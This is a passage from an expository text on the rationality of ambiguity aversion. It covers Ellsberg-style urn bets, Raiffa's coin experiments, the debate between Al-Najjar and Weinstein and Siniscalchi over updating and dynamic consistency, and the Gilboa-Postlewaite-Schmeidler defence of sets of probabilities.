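After both videos, people bet on white much less often when the experimenters offered to toss the coin for them. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a considered attitude, since theories such as maxmin allow the bet on white only when the coin is not available. However, the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance, and subjects who saw only the argument for the coin moved the other way. People's choices on reflection seem to depend on which arguments they have heard. Even with both videos and the coin available, 23% made a choice that neither expected utility nor the main theories of ambiguity permit.

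Raiffa's coin also complicates other experiments. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that many experimenters pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision. If that choice is made after the uncertainty is resolved, someone who bets on an event of unknown probability in one decision and against it in another has a 50% chance of winning whether or not the event occurs. Subjects who notice this can avoid the ambiguity, and will then appear not to mind it.

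### News about the ball

The strongest argument against calling Mira's choices rational concerns what she does when she learns more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test, under which a decision is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analyzed. They think Mira would regret her choices once she saw where they lead.

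Suppose she plans to bet on "black or yellow", but will first hear whether the ball is yellow and may then switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, she wins either way. If it is not yellow and she updates every probability function in her set, the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she switches. Before hearing anything, she valued "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/3. If her utility equals money, she would therefore pay up to $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

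If she keeps to her plan instead, a cost she can no longer recover may affect her choice. Suppose a bet pays $100 on yellow if she has paid a fee in advance, and nothing on yellow otherwise. If the fee is $30, her best plan is to pay it and bet on black if the ball is not yellow, which is worth $36.67. If the fee is $40, that plan is worth only $26.67, so she does better to keep the money and bet on red, which is worth $33.33. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she therefore bets on black if she has paid and on red if she has not, even though she has the same evidence and the same two bets in both cases.

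Eran Hanany and Klibanoff proposed updating rules that let people keep to such plans. After paying the fee, Mira discards the probability functions that give black a chance below 1/6. Red and black then have the same worst-case probability, 1/3, so she can bet on black as planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she is choosing her beliefs to suit her plan, when only evidence should change them.

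They offer another explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, as a used-car dealer does. Being wary of such offers is sensible, and people may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect a trade-off among three properties we would like a theory to have: it allows any attitude to ambiguity, it makes decisions depend only on what can still happen, and it has people carry out their plans. No theory can have all three, just as no one can make the Allais choices and satisfy all of Hammond's conditions. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein are stating a preference about which property to give up.

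Siniscalchi also denies that Mira dislikes information. In his account, when she refuses news, she gives up information to keep control over her later choice. Suppose she can bet on "red or yellow" or on black alone, and may first learn whether the ball is yellow. Without the news, her best bet is "red or yellow", worth 1/3. If she could commit in advance, she would use the news to bet on black when the ball is not yellow and on "red or yellow" when it is. This plan wins on any ball that is not red, so it is worth 2/3 and the news is valuable. Without commitment, she will still choose "red or yellow" after hearing that the ball is not yellow, and the value falls back to 1/3.

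Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this with a smoker who throws away cigarettes. The smoker cannot remove the urge by reasoning, but Mira could change how she deals with uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that we should give her time to reconsider, then accept whatever preferences she still has. This shows that her behaviour can be consistent. No one can settle by logic alone whether many people would keep these preferences after seeing that they would pay $33 to avoid learning a relevant fact.

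Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler offer a different defence in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argue that, without information, any choice of the probabilities Savage's axioms require is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. They think rationality requires a compromise between making consistent choices and having good reasons for one's beliefs. In *Rationality of belief* (2012), they argue that precise probabilities are not sufficient for rational belief either. For example, someone who is certain of being a genius can conclude from every failed exam that the examiners are fools, and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

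This supports having a set of probabilities, but it doesn't yet support judging bets by the worst case. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the two. One option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability function in the set. This ranking has gaps, like Ines's ranking of careers, and it leaves red and black unranked. When the agent must choose anyway, the maxmin rule fills the gaps cautiously, by comparing the options' lowest expected utilities. Another rule could fill them differently, so a lack of evidence permits Mira's caution without requiring it.

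The defence is also weaker for the urn than for many real decisions. Mira has the same information about black as about yellow, which is some reason to give each a probability of 1/3. A government deciding how to prepare for a new kind of technology has no such symmetry, so any precise probability it chose would be much harder to justify.
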